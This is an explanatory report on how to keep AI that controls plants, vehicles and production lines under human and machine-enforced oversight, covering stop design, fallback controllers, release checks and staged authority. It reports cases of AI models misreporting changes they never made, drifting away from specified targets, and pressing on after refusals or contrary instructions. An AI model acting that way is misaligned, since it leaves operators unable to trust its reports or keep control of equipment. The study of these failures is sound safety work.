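People who work with AI agents gradually stop approving each step. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and interrupting it when needed. This is sensible for files with a good backup, but an operator who supervises a valve this way may interrupt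 only after the tank has started to drain.

A plant can measure whether its approvers still check proposals by mixing known bad ones in with the real ones and having software discard the bad ones even if someone approves them. An approver who refuses 18 of 20 bad proposals has a catch rate of roughly 90%, while one who refuses 6 of 20 is mostly approving without checking. It also helps to ask the approver for a tank's level before showing her the AI's proposal, so that she has to read the independent gauge.

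### Which decisions should go to a person

The strongest argument for keeping people involved is that they can use information and judgment that nobody built into the system. At Atchison, for example, someone who knew the pipes could have noticed the misplaced hose. A person can also question a command's purpose. Software can verify that a truckload of soil is going to the approved site, but someone still has to decide whether the site should receive it.

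Machine-enforced limits work better than human approval where speed and repetition matter. An interlock responds in a fraction of a second and applies the same rule to the 1,440th command of the day as to the first. Fatigue and pressure from managers to make exceptions don't affect it. But it applies a bad rule or acts on a false reading just as consistently.

Software should allow frequent commands with measurable limits, such as small setpoint changes, if they stay within a range that a person has approved. Anything that can cause harm faster than a person can react also needs an automatic limit. Individual human approval makes more sense for rare commands that can wait, especially if they are hard to undo and the approver can check something the AI can't. For example, a technician can look inside a machine before approving a restart after maintenance.

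Some actions need both human approval and software limits. A person might decide to open a floodgate after checking that nobody is on the riverbank, while software limits how fast the gate moves.

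## Stopping safely when something goes wrong

A command can pass every check and still go wrong while the equipment is moving. A motor might overheat, a cable might break, or the computer that runs the AI might crash. The usual response is to stop, but the safe way to stop depends on the equipment. It could mean closing or opening a valve, or cutting the power or leaving it on, and the wrong choice can cause an accident.

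A safe state is a condition in which equipment can remain without causing harm. A valve that feeds fuel to a burner should usually fail closed, because fuel that keeps flowing after the flame goes out can explode, while a valve that supplies cooling water to a hot reactor should usually fail open. Engineers often build this behavior into the valve with a spring. Air pressure normally holds the valve against the spring, and if the pressure fails, the spring moves the valve to its safe position without a computer.

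Valve V-101 has a motor but no spring, so it stays where it is when the power fails, perhaps 40% open with the tank still filling. The safety system's second valve, further up the pipe, should therefore have a spring that closes it when the power fails.

These choices have exceptions. If a cooling pipe leaks into a furnace full of molten metal, the water can flash into steam and explode, so an open water valve makes things worse. Different parts of a single machine may also need different treatment. If the power fails while a robot arm is carrying an engine, brakes can lock the arm's joints, but a vacuum gripper will lose suction and drop the engine unless it has a backup supply.

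### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

| Category | What happens to the power | Where it works well | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off immediately | A small drill that stops within a second | A heavy machine keeps coasting |
| 1 | Stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | A heavy drum that its motor can brake | The motor and its electronics must still work |
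| 2 | Stays on after the machine has stopped | A robot pausing with a load | A faulty command can start it again |

Braking a machine with its motor can be safer than cutting the power immediately. A heavy drum might coast for 90 seconds without power when its motor could have braked it in 6, and a worker whose sleeve is caught in the drum needs the faster stop. Designers can add a timer that cuts the power after, say, 8 seconds in case the motor's electronics have failed.

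The standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1. Category 2 is fine for a pause in production, but it doesn't protect someone reaching into the machine.

### Where a driverless car should stop

For vehicles, the usual term for a safe stopped state is minimal risk condition. The entry *Minimal risk condition* in the vocabulary of BSI, the British standards body, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision. Where and how soon a vehicle should stop depends on its location and the fault. On a highway, a car with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might stop immediately.

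The fault may also rule out the best way to stop. Braking in a straight line requires little more than working brakes. The car also has to locate its lane to stay in it through a curve, and it has to detect the traffic beside it to reach the shoulder. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets minimum requirements for the two simplest of these maneuvers, the straight stop and the stop within the lane.

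The term "minimal risk condition" is misleading because a car can meet the definition while standing somewhere dangerous. The draft UN rules use "mitigated risk condition" instead. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules set out when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it should do so or exactly what the end state should be. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from an engineering association, points out that the draft requires companies to report a failure to reach the condition, but not a successful stop in an unsafe place. Statistics based on those reports could therefore leave out a car that stopped in a fast lane.

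### The Cruise crash

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from reports by investigators Cruise hired. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped about 1.8 seconds after the impact.

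The taxi's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, it began to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition, with the pedestrian still underneath. The taxi dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The investigators identified no hardware or software failure. Pulling over would have been sensible after a light bump from the side, but it was dangerous here because the car had misjudged what happened. Koopman suggests that criticism of Cruise's cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to make them clear the lane quickly.

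A fallback action is also a physical action, so it needs its own check. Koopman argues that before a car moves after a collision, the position of every vulnerable road user should be known, including anyone who might be underneath, and that a brief wait for remote assistance is justified. In this case, remote staff connected within 5 seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. The street had a 25 mph speed limit, so a short wait there would probably have done little harm.

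One of the taxi's cameras showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them. Her body resisted the car's movement and made a wheel spin, and a much simpler check for wheel slip stopped the car. Without that check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24 and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. The investigation report that Cruise (2024) released found that staff had played or tried to play the full video for regulators but hadn't pointed out the dragging, and that connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly.

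### The Wuhan stoppage

The Cruise car moved when it should have stayed still. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service failed in the opposite way, stopping in traffic in the Chinese city of Wuhan and staying there. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. Some cars stood in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026).

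Police reported no injuries, although Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) mentions some collisions. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step into heavy traffic. Local media reported that some stayed in the cars for nearly two hours (Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026)).

For *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) interviewed a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. After about half an hour, a recorded message attributed the stop to a "network issue." The car left the main roadway only after its emergency call system responded. Another passenger said the system had repeatedly cut off his emergency calls, and that he had phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

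The cause is still uncertain. The police called it a system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's servers than suffered a fault in their driving software. A July commentary on the Chinese news site Ifeng states as fact that the lost connection triggered the cars' minimal-risk response, stopping where they were. That would fit the passengers' accounts, but *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported later that month that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause.

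In April, China suspended new permits for driverless vehicles. The suspension kept companies from adding to their fleets, starting test projects or expanding to new cities, according to unnamed people cited in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. By late July, after an industry-wide review, some cities were issuing permits again. Baidu's cars returned to Wuhan in stages. Residents saw some with safety drivers in early July, and Ifeng's technology desk reported on August 3 that passengers could book rides again in three parts of the city.

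### One fault in every car

Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling on any given evening. On average, one car stalls per evening, and the chance of ten or more stalling on the same evening is about 1 in 9 million. Suppose instead that the cars stall only when a server they all depend on fails, which happens on 1 evening in 1,000. The average is still one stalled car per evening, but when the server fails, all 1,000 cars stall on the same evening.

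A company that staffs for the average number of stalled cars won't have enough people to help when a failed connection stops many at once. If ten crews each need 20 minutes per car, they can clear 30 cars an hour, so 100 stalled cars would take them more than three hours. The company also has to test what the whole fleet does when the connection fails, at least in simulation, because testing cars one at a time won't reveal this problem.

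Cars can also share a mobile network, a map, a software version or a security certificate that expires on the same day everywhere. The San Francisco blackout showed that an external event can also disrupt many cars in a fleet at once. Companies can reduce the risk by updating a few cars at a time and dividing the fleet among separate servers, but the most useful protection is each car's ability to leave traffic without outside help. According to the Ifeng commentary, the final draft of a Chinese national standard required a car's onboard system to respond reasonably on its own when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that the standard takes effect on July 1, 2027.

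A command that stops the whole fleet is also a shared risk. A company needs one in case it discovers a dangerous software error, but a mistaken click could repeat what happened in Wuhan. The command would be safer if it made each car leave the traffic lane before stopping, except when the error makes driving too dangerous.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The wheel-slip check on the Cruise car worked without recognizing the pedestrian. A design called Simplex makes wider use of such simple protections. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s for equipment whose best software is too complicated to verify fully. A complex controller normally runs the equipment, while a simple, verified one stands by. A monitor, which engineers must also verify, switches to the simple controller while recovery is still possible.

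For a tank, the simple controller might only close the valve, and the monitor has to allow for the closing time. For a vehicle that brakes in a straight line, the latest switching point is its stopping distance from the obstacle:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the deceleration. A vehicle moving at 10 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², needs 5 + 8.3 = 13.3 meters to stop.

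| Speed | Distance on a dry road (6 m/s²) | Distance on a slippery road (3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 13.3 m | 21.7 m |
| 20 m/s | 43.3 m | 76.7 m |
| 30 m/s | 90.0 m | 165.0 m |

Doubling the speed from 10 to 20 m/s more than triples the stopping distance, because the braking part grows with the square of the speed. The range of the sensors therefore limits how fast the AI may drive. If they reliably detect obstacles only 40 meters ahead, a vehicle at 20 m/s is already past its switching point when an obstacle appears, so the monitor would have to keep the speed below about 19 m/s.

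Even 43.3 meters may be too short, because the formula assumes a constant speed during the delay. If the vehicle is accelerating at 2 m/s² when the monitor triggers the switch, it reaches 21 m/s before the brakes act and needs 47 meters in total to stop. If the monitor checks only every tenth of a second, the vehicle may travel another 2 meters before the monitor detects the problem.

The delay also mattered in the Cruise crash. When the pedestrian entered the taxi's lane, she was about 6.6 meters ahead, and the taxi was moving at 8.2 m/s. Braking at 6 m/s², the taxi would need 5.6 meters to stop, so it had to start braking within about 0.1 seconds to avoid hitting her. It sent its braking command about half a second after she entered the lane. According to the investigators, braking immediately would have avoided the collision.

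By the same formula, a driver who approaches a stopped car at 20 m/s and takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 63 meters to stop. On a curved, elevated road at night, the driver might not see the stopped car from that far away, so it was partly luck that nobody was injured in Wuhan.

Simplex is very hard to apply to cars because a fallback controller that can cross two lanes of traffic to reach the shoulder needs much of the same perception software as the AI it replaces, whereas one that closes a valve can be simple. A designer can provide several fallbacks, such as stopping in a straight line or pulling over, and have the car use the best one that its working sensors allow. Engineers can verify the straight stop thoroughly but will have less confidence in the pull-over maneuver.

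### When the signal stops

The monitor also has to detect if the AI stops working. A common method is a heartbeat, a short message that one component sends at regular intervals. If several in a row fail to arrive, the receiver starts the fallback.

Allowing more missed messages before stopping reduces false stops but delays the response to a real failure. Suppose an AI sends ten heartbeats a second and the network randomly loses 1% of them. A receiver that reacts to three misses in a row will stop the equipment unnecessarily almost once a day. If it waits for five, a false stop happens about once in 32 years, but it reacts 0.2 seconds later, and a car moving at 20 m/s travels 4 meters farther in that time. A fleet of 1,000 cars would still have a false stop about every 12 days. The real rate could be much higher because networks often lose many messages in a row, for example in a tunnel.

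A heartbeat is only useful if it comes from the part whose failure it is meant to detect. If a separate communications program sends it, the messages may continue after the planning software has frozen. A better design attaches the heartbeat to each new plan and has the receiver check that the plan is new.

The response should also depend on which connection has failed. If the car's own planner stops responding, the car must act within a fraction of a second. If the car loses only its connection to the company, it can still detect its surroundings and steer, so it has time to find a parking place. But if a person is driving the car remotely, losing the connection leaves it without a driver.

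In a plant, a PLC normally keeps the last value it received. If an AI sets valve V-101 to 40% open and then crashes, the valve stays there, and the tank could overflow in 6 minutes. To prevent this, if no new command arrives within 30 seconds, the PLC might switch to its own flow control with a safe target and call the operator. The wait must be short enough for the valve to close within the process safety time.

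### Handing control to a person

A person can take over only if they are available and have time to understand the situation. Some cars drive themselves but require a human driver to be ready to take over. Draft Chinese rules would require these cars to carry out a minimal-risk strategy, such as moving out of the way of traffic and stopping, if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over (Caixin Global's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026)).

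Remote takeover can't help if the connection has failed, so someone has to go to the car. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, Shanghai has required companies since October 30, 2026 to send staff within 15 minutes when a driverless vehicle in a test or demonstration program is immobilized. That is reasonable for one car, but a company could struggle to comply if 100 cars stopped at once.

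The handover can also cause a sudden movement. Suppose the AI is holding valve V-101 at 40%, but the operator's manual control is still set to 80% from last week. If she switches to manual, the valve jumps to 80%. Engineers prevent this with bumpless transfer, in which the manual setting follows the valve's current position until she takes over. The system must also block the AI's commands from that moment, or the AI may reverse her changes while she is trying to fix the problem.

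### Starting again

Under IEC 60204-1, resetting an emergency stop must not restart the machine. The reset only makes a restart possible, and someone must then give a separate start command. The Cruise car required no such command after its emergency stop, so it effectively restarted itself a twentieth of a second later.

Before restarting equipment, someone has to find out why it stopped and whether conditions have changed. For example, if the stirrer in a chemical reactor stops while a pump keeps adding an ingredient, the liquids may form separate layers. Returning the stirrer to its earlier setting then mixes them all at once, and the reaction can release heat faster than the cooling system can remove it.

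Old commands are another hazard. An AI may have sent commands while the controller was offline, and the controller should discard them when it reconnects, along with any permissions issued before the stop. The AI should then make a new plan from new measurements. A fleet of cars should restart a few at a time in case the original fault is still there.

### Keeping the stop independent of the AI

An emergency stop button should open a circuit that cuts power to the actuator or triggers a separate controller, because a touchscreen button won't work if the AI's software has frozen the computer behind it. The stop system also needs its own power supply or must work without power, as a spring-closed valve does. It shouldn't rely only on the AI's measurements, since a stuck gauge could give the AI and the stop system the same wrong reading.

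The AI should be able to request a stop but never to delay, cancel or reset one. Its requests need limits too, because an unnecessary stop can also be dangerous. For example, an AI that suspects a fault in a car's sensors might trigger a maneuver to get the car out of traffic, but it shouldn't be able to cut the car's power on an expressway.

It is difficult to fully separate a vehicle's emergency stopping system from its normal driving system, because both act on the same wheels and usually use the same brakes. Designers can still include two brake controllers with separate power supplies, so that one can stop the car if the other fails.

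An independent stop can also fail without anyone noticing, because it may do nothing for years. Suppose a safety valve jams on average once in 50 years, and only a test reveals the jam. The average chance of finding it jammed when it is needed is roughly half the test interval divided by 50 years, which is 1% with a test every year and 5% with a test every five years. The test should move the valve itself, since testing only the software won't reveal a jam.

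## Letting AI change a running production line

A mistake on a running production line affects everything the line makes until someone notices, as with the empty boxes in the earlier packing-line example. The extent of the damage also depends on what kind of change the AI is allowed to make.

### Four kinds of change

| Change | Example on a juice line | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint within its usual range | Pasteurizer from 74.0°C to 74.5°C | Juice made until someone changes it back |
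| Product recipe | New times and temperatures for a less acidic juice | Every batch of that juice, including next month's |
| Order of operations | Rinsing the filler while a worker changes its parts | Every product, and anyone relying on the old order |
| Control program | New logic for a missing bottle | Everything the controller runs, possibly its interlocks |

Changing the order of operations can be dangerous even when each step is safe on its own. Suppose an AI finds that it could cut a 40-minute changeover by 10 minutes by rinsing the filler while a worker fits new bottle guides. Staff have approved both steps, but doing them at the same time puts the worker next to hot, pressurized cleaning fluid.

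A small edit can also have wide effects. The setting that determines how strongly a controller reacts to an error may be a single number, but changing it alters the response to every later disturbance. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes a language model that proposes controller changes for machines that wind material such as film from one roll to another. Each change must pass a simulation before it is applied. The simulated machine has to stay within its limits without abrupt changes in torque, and the control quality must not get worse. The software also prepares a way to return to the old settings.

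A recipe can pass every software check and still make a bad product. In the X-ray mirror project, Penkov and colleagues wanted a pattern of layers that repeated every 6.85 nanometers. The language model's first recipe passed validation without a warning but produced a spacing of 8.25 nanometers, about 20% too large. Carbon was building up about 30% faster than the laboratory's outdated records indicated. A second mirror made from the same recipe had nearly the same fault, so consistent results didn't mean the recipe was right.

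The model corrected the recipe after receiving measurements of the mirrors. The error fell to 2.3% and then to 0.8%, within the 3% limit the researchers had set beforehand. They had also made sure the model couldn't alter the measurements. A factory could do the same by holding the first batch of a new recipe until someone has measured it, but only if the factory can accept losing that batch.

### When small changes add up

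Suppose the juice needs heat treatment equivalent to at least 30 seconds at 72°C. A standard formula converts the actual treatment:

F = t × 10^((T − 72)/z)

Here t is the time in seconds, T is the temperature, and z is the rise in temperature that makes the heat ten times as effective, for example 7°C. An AI may speed up the line by up to 15% and lower the temperature by up to 0.5°C.

| Setting | Time | Temperature | Equivalent time at 72°C |
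|---|---|---|---|
| Approved starting point | 20 s | 74.0°C | 38.6 s |
| Faster line | 17.4 s | 74.0°C | 33.6 s |
| Lower temperature | 20 s | 73.5°C | 32.8 s |
| Both | 17.4 s | 73.5°C | 28.5 s |

Either change alone is safe, but together they leave the juice undertreated. The release check therefore has to calculate F as well as check each setpoint's range.

Small changes to one setpoint can also add up. A limit of 0.1°C per hour still allows 2.4°C in a day. A daily limit of 1°C prevents that, but if it resets every midnight, the setpoint can still move 7°C in a week. The limit on total change should apply from the last value a person approved, and only a new approval should reset it.

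Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, found this kind of drift in a simulated column that separates two liquids by boiling. Every five minutes, a language model proposed purity targets for the top and bottom products. A release check ran each proposal forward 30 minutes in a copy of the simulation and checked the results against nine limits.

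Under one set of conditions, the flow into the column rose by 20%. Without the check, the model stopped using the specification as its target in 6 of 10 runs and began using the column's drifting purity instead. The bottom product was supposed to contain 1% of the lighter liquid, but in one example it was moving toward 69%.

The first steps of the drift still passed the check because each kept the column within all nine limits for the next 30 minutes. The check blocked later steps near the 3% limit, which greatly reduced the worst errors. But it fell back to the last target it had accepted, which had already drifted. When the model finally proposed returning to the specification, the check rejected the change because such a large jump was physically impossible.

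A limit on total change from the specification would have caught the drift earlier. The fallback should also be a gradual return to an approved value. Rosenthal found a simpler remedy for this particular fault: after a one-line clarification in the model's instructions, none of 10 runs drifted. Such a clarification is well worth adding, but it fixes only a failure that someone has already noticed.

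People cause creeping change too. In December 1999, a light aircraft lost all engine power just after taking off from Moorabbin airport in Australia, and the pilot made a forced landing. According to *It All Adds up* (Kerin, 2022), investigators traced the problem to a series of changes in how a refinery made the fuel. The event grounded up to 5,000 aircraft.

### Limits on a real air-handling plant

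The release check that Joo and Kim placed between their language models and the Korean air-handling plant is a good example of limits on small changes. It enforced a list of allowed setpoints, permitted ranges, limits per step, per hour and in total, and a waiting time between changes. It also checked for recent human changes so that the AI would not undo an operator's work. It read each new value back from the plant and recorded every command, including the 25 of 61 that it rejected.

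In eight runs, the models had to raise the dew point of the air leaving a test chamber from below −24°C to between −24°C and −21°C. They could set the humidity target from 3% to 7%. All eight runs succeeded within 15 to 21 minutes of the first accepted command. In one run, the model raised the humidity target from 5% to 6%, then lowered it to 5.5% when the dew point approached the −21°C limit.

In six other runs, the model's task was to warm the chamber by 0.6°C, and any rise from 0.3°C to 0.9°C counted as success. Four runs succeeded, after about an hour. The chamber warmed by less than 0.2°C for each degree added to the supply air, and the air's setpoint could move by only 3°C in total, so the model could reach the accepted range but probably not 0.6°C. In one run, it kept requesting changes after using up the 3°C, and five refusals in a row ended the run.

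The two unsuccessful runs started with a chamber still warm from other experiments, and in one the model sent no command for three hours, so these runs provide little evidence about whether the limits were too tight.

The runs also left parts of the software largely untested. Nobody else changed a setpoint during them, and the rule about recent human changes never caused a refusal. The researchers restored the original setpoint after every run, so they couldn't observe drift over weeks. In the run where a model reported five changes it had never made, it twice detected that the setpoint hadn't moved and attributed this to the plant.

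### The Fadhili gas plant

The AI agents that control gas treatment at Aramco's Fadhili plant work on a much larger scale. Natural gas arrives there with acid gases such as hydrogen sulfide, and a liquid called an amine absorbs them. Steam then heats the amine to drive out the gases so the plant can reuse it.

According to Yokogawa (2025), its engineers first built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents in it and evaluated their reliability. They then introduced the agents in three phases, section by section, until the agents controlled the core of the process. Engineer Live's *AI agency* adds that the simulator tests covered a wide range of disturbances and the agents' behavior near limits. The engineers connected the agents to the existing control system and left the plant's interlocks and other safety functions in place.

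In the companies' initial results, the plant used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and operators intervened manually far less often. These savings are substantial for a large gas plant, but they don't show how safely the agents achieved them. Using less steam can leave more acid gas in the amine, which then absorbs less from the gas it treats next. To judge the savings, an outsider would need to know the purity of the treated gas before and after the change.

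Neither company seems to have published how many of the agents' commands the control system rejected, how often an interlock tripped, or how often operators took over because something had gone wrong. Yokogawa wrote in October 2025 that a detailed evaluation was under way, but the results don't appear to be public. Fadhili is therefore good evidence that AI can run such a process, but it provides little information about how often the AI fails.

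### Management of change

Process plants have a procedure for deciding which changes need a review, called management of change. The US version, in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, covers changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. It exempts a "replacement in kind", such as a new pump that meets the old pump's design specification. Before any other change, the plant must consider:

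- the technical reason for it
- its effect on safety and health
- which operating procedures need to change
- how long it will last
- who must authorize it

The plant must tell affected workers about the change before restarting the equipment. It must also update its safety documents, which include the safe upper and lower limits for quantities such as temperature and pressure.

Failing to document a process change can contribute to a fatal accident. On June 2, 2011, a storage tank at a British refinery exploded and killed four people. AIChE's *Effects from Changes May Take Years to Appear* (2023) explains that an undocumented change had sent a waste stream back to the tank.

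Plants normally treat setpoint changes within documented limits as ordinary operation, so an AI can make thousands of them without a review. This is reasonable if someone has worked out the consequences across the whole range, including combinations of setpoints. A new recipe, a different order of operations or a program change should go through the full procedure, even if the AI can make the change in a second.

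An AI can write the technical justification for a change, but a person has to check it against the plant's measurements. The AI shouldn't authorize its own proposal, and neither should a second copy of the same model, which is likely to make the same mistakes. In critical industrial networks, a second specialist often has to check even a human expert's change, and Timo Lindfors of Advania told ETN that AI needs comparable control.

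Just as a plant is required to inform workers of a change, it needs to inform the AI. If the plant replaces a pump, the AI's instructions have to describe how the new pump behaves. A note in a searchable log may not be enough. Joo and Kim gave their models a tool for searching the plant's operating journal, but the models used it in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials. The models did use the journal's lessons when Joo and Kim put them directly in the prompt.

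Replacing the model or editing its instructions can change every later decision, so the plant should review these changes too. Penkov and colleagues switched to a different Claude model after their first run on the real machine and edited the instructions seven times during the project. They logged the reason for each edit. A plant would need the same record to investigate a fault later.

### Lockout

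Lockout protects people who work on a machine by physically disconnecting its energy. A worker turns off a breaker or closes a valve and puts a personal lock on it, so nobody can start the machine until that worker removes the lock. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019), a US workplace safety rule, doesn't count push buttons, selector switches and other control circuits as energy-isolating devices. These controls can send a machine a command to stay still, but they don't disconnect its energy.

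This also excludes software. OSHA (2008) told the chewing-gum maker Wrigley that employers may not rely on a programmable logic controller (PLC) instead of lockout to keep a machine still, and listed program errors among the dangers. OSHA allows a narrow exception for small, routine tasks during production if the employer can show that the protection is effective. A release check that refuses every start command is useful, but a worker inside the machine still needs lockout.

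Much of a product changeover also requires lockout. OSHA (2006) explains that setting up a machine generally counts as servicing, because it is done to prepare for production and not during it.

An AI can list the energy sources a worker has to isolate, or warn that a lock is still in place. It should never treat the end of the scheduled work as proof that the worker has left. The lock's main advantage is that it protects the worker even if the AI makes this mistake.

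### A changeover on a filling line

Suppose a line that fills half-liter bottles with apple juice has to switch to orange juice in one-liter bottles, and an AI coordinates the work.

| Step | Can someone reverse it? | Who could get hurt? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Load the orange juice recipe without activating it | Yes, by deleting it | Nobody |
| 2. Stop feeding bottles and empty the line | Yes, by feeding bottles again | Nobody, if the guards stay closed |
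| 3. Rinse the pipes with sanitizer | No, the juice left in the pipes is lost | Anyone who opens a pipe |
| 4. Fit guides for the taller bottles | Yes, but it takes 15 minutes | The worker, so the machine needs lockout |
| 5. Flush out the sanitizer with water, then juice | Yes, by flushing again | Nobody yet |
| 6. Fill and hold 50 test bottles | No, but the loss is only 50 bottles | Nobody, if they stay in the factory |
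| 7. Start full production | No, a bad batch is scrap | Customers, once it ships |

The batch is at risk from step 5 onward. Suppose a partly blocked filter slows the water, but the AI still ends the flush on a timer, leaving 60 liters of diluted sanitizer in the pipes. At 50 one-liter bottles a minute, the liquid would fill at least 60 bottles in a little over a minute. The 50 test bottles would reveal the mistake if someone tested them before step 7. A sensor that distinguishes sanitizer from water would reveal it earlier, so the AI should be unable to start filling until the sensor shows that the sanitizer is gone.

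A similar mistake sent about three dozen students in Camden, New Jersey, to hospitals in March 2022. NY1 (2022) reports that Guida's Dairy had sealed and shipped cartons containing a diluted sanitizer that runs through the machines before the milk. The children were 3 to 5 years old, and the main symptom was vomiting, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022). All were treated and released. There is no indication that AI was involved, but the case shows that a failed rinse can quickly become a public health problem once the packages are sealed.

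The most dangerous moment for the worker is between steps 4 and 5. If the AI starts the flush as soon as it detects that the new guides are in place, the worker may still have a hand in the filler. The flush must wait until the worker has removed the lock and confirmed that the machine is clear. While it waits, the AI could safely check the recipe or order more bottles.

### Expanding authority in stages

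It makes sense to give an AI more authority only as evidence accumulates. According to ETN, Lindfors expects companies to start with tasks where they can contain any problems, then loosen the limits as those tasks go well. He knew of no industrial site in Finland where AI changes the network without human approval.

For a production line, the stages could look like this:

| Stage | Evidence needed before the next stage | Events that should reduce authority |
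|---|---|---|
| Observe: the AI reads data and makes predictions | Predictions match measurements for every product and shift | Someone replaces a sensor or moves it |
| Recommend: a person makes each change | Accepted proposals have the predicted effect, and staff can explain the refusals | The AI invents a reading or misses a known fault |
| Act within limits | The plant's log shows no unsafe change, and tests of lost connections and manual takeover succeed | The AI reports a change missing from the log, keeps repeating refused requests or causes a trip |
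| Widen one limit at a time | Engineers have calculated the consequences at the new limit | A new product, model or piece of equipment |

Both the number and the variety of error-free proposals matter. By the rule of thumb used earlier, 300 proposals without a serious error show with 95% confidence that the rate of serious errors is below about 1%, and 3,000 show that it is below 0.1%. An AI that makes one proposal an hour needs about four months to reach 3,000. If all 3,000 are for one product in summer, they provide little evidence about the error rate for another product in winter.

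The AI's authority should also depend on the task. In Rosenthal's simulations, the language model's errors were roughly a third as large as a conventional predictive controller's when bringing the column to specification from unusual conditions, but about ten times as large as the controller's when keeping it there after a disturbance. A plant with similar results should let the AI bring the process to specification and then return control to the conventional system.

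Good results with one model may not carry over to another. When Rosenthal repeated the experiment with a second language model, it finished only 33 of 800 runs of the task that the first model had done well. A new model should therefore only recommend changes, or at least act within narrow limits, until it has its own record.

Frequent refusals can be a reason to change a limit, but only after someone has found out why they happen. Raising a limit just because the AI keeps hitting it would be a bad habit. Of 590 refusals in one set of Rosenthal's tests, 534 occurred because the purity specification was exactly at a safety limit, so even normal operation could cross it slightly. Under one set of conditions, the check rejected the specification itself in all 50 runs, ending them immediately. Engineers would need to separate the specification from the limit, perhaps by aiming for a slightly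 lower purity.

Minor departures from instructions also matter. During Penkov and colleagues' project, the control software rejected three uploads because it was set to local control. The model had been instructed to stop in that case but kept checking whether remote control had returned. This did no harm, but on a factory line local control may mean that someone is working on the machine.

The AI's authority should be reduced quickly and automatically, but a person should decide whether to expand it. If software narrows the AI's limits after an unexplained trip, the factory loses some efficiency until someone investigates. If the reduction has to wait for a meeting, the AI keeps the same authority for days.

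### The cost of slow approval

Waiting for approval can cost money. Suppose the best setting for a cooling system changes every 30 minutes with the weather, and using the right one saves $60 an hour. If each approval takes 10 minutes, the factory loses a third of the saving, or about $175,000 a year in continuous operation. If a spoiled batch costs $50,000, the approvals would have to prevent about four spoiled batches a year to pay for themselves.

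Slow approval can also be unsafe. If a pump fails and a reactor starts to warm up, a correct adjustment in the first minute may prevent an emergency shutdown, which has risks of its own. *From Detection to Action* (2026) proposes AI agents for recovering from such faults. The agents have limited time to produce a plan, fixed software checks the plan against the interlocks and operating limits, and a safety fallback takes over if they find no acceptable plan.

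Approving a range for the cooling system in advance avoids most of the delay. New recipes and programs rarely need an answer within minutes, so reviewing them more slowly does much less harm.

Approving a range doesn't fully answer the objection about emergencies, because people can't approve a range for a fault they haven't imagined. An AI might find a good response that no procedure contains, but it would be acting outside the conditions it was tested in, and the plant's measurements may be wrong. Until there is evidence that the AI handles such faults better than the existing fallback, the fallback should act first, and the AI can recommend what to do next.

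## What laws and safety standards require

A factory can choose how quickly to extend an AI's authority, but only within limits that others set. Breaking a law can lead to a fine or a ban on sales. Companies have to follow technical standards only when a law or contract requires it. Government agencies also publish voluntary guidance, including the most specific recommendations on AI in industrial plants.

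### The joint guidance of December 2025

On December 3, 2025, CISA and eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain published principles for AI in operational technology (OT). The principles are meant for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids and waterworks.

The agencies advise these companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because an AI may respond too slowly and partly because a problem can grow before operators know about it. They also want companies to be able to return every AI-run process to conventional automation or manual control, and to decide beforehand how poor the AI's performance must be before they switch. Manual control is a fallback only if staff can still do it, and the agencies warn that people lose the skill when they rely on AI.

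The guidance also recommends logging the AI under its own identity, separate from those of people and ordinary machines. If an AI opens valve V-101 through the shift supervisor's login, the log will show that the supervisor opened it, and an investigator may never learn that the AI did.

The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Deciding whether to shut down a reactor is clearly a safety decision. Moving a humidity setpoint within fixed limits, as in the Korean air-handling runs, probably isn't, although the guidance doesn't specify which decisions count.

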